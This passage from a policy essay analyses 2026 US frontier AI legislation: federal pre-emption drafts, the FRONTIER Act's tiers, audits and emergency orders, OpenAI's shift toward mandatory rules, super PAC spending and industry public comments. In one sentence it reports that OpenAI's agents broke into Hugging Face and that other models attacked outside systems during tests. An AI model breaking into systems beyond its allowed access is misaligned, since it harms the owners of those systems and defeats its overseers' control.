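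The auditor would also have judged whether the developer's framework was adequate, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. An auditor who judges adequacy could stop a developer from keeping its discretion by writing a framework that promises very little.

The ban on state laws would have expired after three years, so developers would have gained only three years of uniform rules. Broadband Breakfast reported that the federal publishing and audit duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them, but the summary from Trahan's office gives an expiry date only for the ban. If the duties had no expiry date, developers would have been bound by them permanently and would also have faced new state laws from the fourth year.

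Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the federal draft. We would expect this from groups that object to differences between state laws. But the Business Software Alliance had opposed California's register of auditors because it feared compulsory audits, and the federal draft it supported made audits compulsory immediately.

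Most software companies had little to lose from their support, though. Only a handful of frontier developers would have had to hire an auditor, while every company that develops AI models would have been exempt from state laws on model development. To conclude that firms mind the patchwork of state laws more than the requirements themselves, we would need to see the frontier developers accept the audits.

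Most of the public opposition came from people who wanted stricter rules or wanted states to remain free to set their own. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, objected to the pre-emption. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Broadband Breakfast describes a letter in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the provision in court to get state measures struck down.

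Obernolte and Trahan revised the safety part over seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Developer | Threshold | Main added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
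| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework and follow it; have an annual audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Pay a licensed verifier to assess the company's safety measures continuously, with access to unredacted records |

The spending thresholds cover the previous three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), breaking these duties could cost a developer $1 million per violation per day. A 90-day breach could therefore bring a $90 million fine, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

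The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

On paper, the FRONTIER Act takes away more discretion than the state laws it would override. A developer that objects mainly to the requirements themselves should therefore prefer the laws of California, New York and Illinois, while one that objects mainly to the differences between those laws might accept the bill, at least if it thought an emergency order unlikely. If it expected a 1 percent chance each year of an order that would cost it $1 billion in sales, the expected loss from the order alone would be $10 million a year, enough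 to cancel the whole gain from uniformity in the earlier example.

A few days later, the office of Rep. Lori Trahan published *What They're Saying*, a list of supporters that includes no AI developer. It quotes people from nine organisations, mostly research institutes and groups that want stronger AI safety rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". A sponsor's press office chooses whom to quote, so a company's absence doesn't show that it opposed the bill.

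A remark by Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, is a better sign of developers' views. In September he said that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). He didn't list emergency orders. If he was right, the bill's inexpensive duties were no longer in dispute, and any remaining disagreement would be about the government's power to stop a model.

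### From ceiling to floor

In November 2026 the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act, under which the Act would set minimum standards and states could keep or pass more protective laws. The outline would also add audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

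A floor removes much of what companies hoped to gain from a federal law, but how much depends on how state laws differ. If federal law required one audit a year and Illinois required two, a developer could comply with both by having two audits. If one state required it to collect users' identity documents and another forbade it to keep them, it might not be able to comply with both. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave a similar example about age checks at a panel on 1 December. The frontier safety laws in New York and Illinois build on California's, so most of the differences among them are of the first kind, where a developer can comply with every law at once.

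Butler, who sat on the same panel, thought Congress should match the strongest state protections. Companies would then have a common standard, and courts could set aside any state requirement that directly contradicted the federal law. The courts would still have to decide what counts as "more protective". A state that required fewer audits but published them in full could argue that its law was stronger, and a company could dispute this.

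Schruers told the panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers also wanted lawmakers to define what an audit measures before requiring one, perhaps using established international standards. Both answers suggest that he objects to differences between rules and uncertainty about what they require.

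CCIA's evidence for pre-emption doesn't show whether the differences between state AI laws matter more than their strictness. Its chief economist estimated that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Faster adoption could follow from uniform rules or from weaker ones. CCIA could settle the matter by naming strict federal duties it would accept in exchange for pre-emption.

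### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

In early 2025, OpenAI wanted a voluntary federal framework. But its policy agenda of 3 June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) supported a federal law requiring a government centre to evaluate the most capable models, along with pre-emption of state laws on the same risks. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

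Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. He wanted these duties to apply only to the few laboratories that develop the most capable systems, and didn't want them to become a policy against open-weight models. He said that until Congress acted, states should keep passing laws and copy one another's, so that the result could later become a national rule. He did not ask for pre-emption, and wrote that harmonising the rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

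One interpretation is that events changed OpenAI's beliefs. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and other models had attacked outside systems during tests. Lehane wrote that "the recent jump in capabilities" was why OpenAI now supported some state bills it had previously declined to endorse. He also argued that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, which goes well beyond paperwork. He was open to tighter requirements later, too, which is hard to explain if the company's aim was to lock in a weak law.

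OpenAI may instead have accepted a mild rule to head off a harsh one. The forestalling argument predicts this change once frightening incidents make a harsh law likely, even if the company's beliefs about the danger of AI stay the same.

The circumstances also fit this account. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted, and this gave them good reason to want calm and predictable politics. Lehane named no federal bill that OpenAI would support. CNBC had reported in July that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law that year, so OpenAI risked little by calling for one in general terms.

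OpenAI already supported compulsory federal evaluations in its June agenda, before the Hugging Face attack, so the summer's incidents can explain only the last part of the shift. This is evidence against a simple version of either account. Both could still be true, because the same incident can convince executives that their models are dangerous and lead voters to demand a law.

Critics close to the White House offered a third explanation, that the companies wanted rules to protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs (NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*). This explanation fits poorly with Lehane's proposal to exempt small developers, though his rules could still burden a new competitor as it approached the frontier.

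OpenAI's later behaviour should be better evidence of its motives than its statement. If it wanted to prevent a harsher law, its support should fade once public anger does. If its beliefs changed, it should be willing to endorse a specific bill with emergency powers, and to keep endorsing it after a few months without public anger.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Alex Bores, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, according to CNBC. By the end of June 2026 the group had spent more than $24 million on primary elections. Of the 28 candidates it supported, 25 had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters.

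The group spent about $8 million opposing Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. That was a third of what it had spent on all primaries. Groups supporting Bores had spent more than twice as much, so his loss doesn't show that the $8 million decided the race.

The main group on the other side is Public First Action, a non-profit with three affiliated PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. It had raised more than $80 million and spent $20 million by the end of June. Anthropic gave it $20 million. The group's spokesman said it could use that money only to educate the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. Anthropic had given nothing more when Axios published *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

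The two groups disagree less about pre-emption than their spending suggests, and their dispute is mostly about how much Congress should require of AI firms before it overrides state laws. Leading the Future wants a national framework and supports the final RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, has fought attempts to override state laws, but told CNBC that pre-emption would be natural if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach".

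Lobbying costs about as much as these campaigns. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) reports that spending on federal AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each set a company record in the first quarter of 2026. The total is weak evidence of opposition to safety rules, because it covers AI policy in general and companies also lobby for bills they like.

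### What $8 million implies about the stakes

Under the condition for opposing, a donor who spends $8 million to lower a rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points must expect the rule to cost them at least $8 million ÷ 0.10 = $80 million. This figure depends heavily on the assumed 10-point reduction.

| Fall in the rule's chance of passing | Smallest loss that justifies $8 million |
| --- | --- |
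| 1 point | $800 million |
| 5 points | $160 million |
| 10 points | $80 million |
| 100 points | $8 million |

Avoiding one developer's paperwork under a single law like the RAISE Act would not justify the spending, even if success were certain. Sharing the cost among donors would not lower the stakes each needs to justify contributing. If each dollar has the same effect, each donor would still need to face a loss of $80 million of its own, because donors can free-ride on one another's contributions.

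This is decent evidence that direct compliance costs are not the donors' motive, but weak evidence about what any frontier developer expects to lose. Many of the donors are not frontier developers. Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, so it could lose money from any law that makes investors more cautious about the industry. If those stakes were worth $10 billion, a 0.8 percent fall in their value would cost it $80 million. Individuals such as Brockman and Lonsdale may also donate because of their political beliefs, in which case we can't work out from their donations how much they expect to lose.

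Bores's law had already passed, so the campaign was not aimed at just one rule. Suppose it also warned other legislators, and this lowered the chances of 20 future bills by 10 percentage points each. The campaign would then be justified if those bills would have caused an average loss of $4 million each. Donors had a recent example in the crypto industry. A crypto super PAC spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress afterwards passed a major law that the industry wanted, though the law might have passed anyway.

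The money may have had the opposite effect. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days, and its organisers told Axios that donors were reacting against the opposing super PACs. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. More than two dozen House members have since joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. This evidence doesn't rule out deterrence, because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too afraid to write. But if the super PACs provoked more support for regulation than they suppressed, they left their donors worse off.

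Compliance costs can't explain Anthropic's donation either, because it went to a group that wants more regulation. If the $20 million raised a law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, the law would have to be worth $200 million to Anthropic for the donation to pay for itself. A law that binds competitors could be worth that much, because it would let Anthropic take precautions without falling behind. Its leaders may also have donated because they think the law would be good for the public.

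### Evidence in public comments

Companies also try to influence federal agencies, which ask for public comments before writing rules or guidance. Scholars have worried that companies could overwhelm regulators with technical information that only the industry has. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by counting the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the citations.

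Businesses cited less than every other group of commenters except individuals. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

Trade associations cited roughly three times as many legal sources as companies did and twice as many government documents, but about the same amount of research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations. This supports the earlier suspicion that a company's own letters give an incomplete picture of its objections, because its association may be making the more detailed case.

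Tran and colleagues think that industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy are hard to reconcile with how little evidence it cites, and that these calls may be a tactic for delay. Their data can't establish this. They did not record whether a comment supported or opposed a proposal, so we don't know whether the companies that cited the least evidence opposed the proposals. A company's best evidence about a rule may also be its own accounts or test results, which it can describe without citing anything.

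The study covers only public comments, and Tran and colleagues note that AI companies have a much larger advantage over other groups in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. A company that argues its case in private meetings has little need to cite many sources in a public comment.
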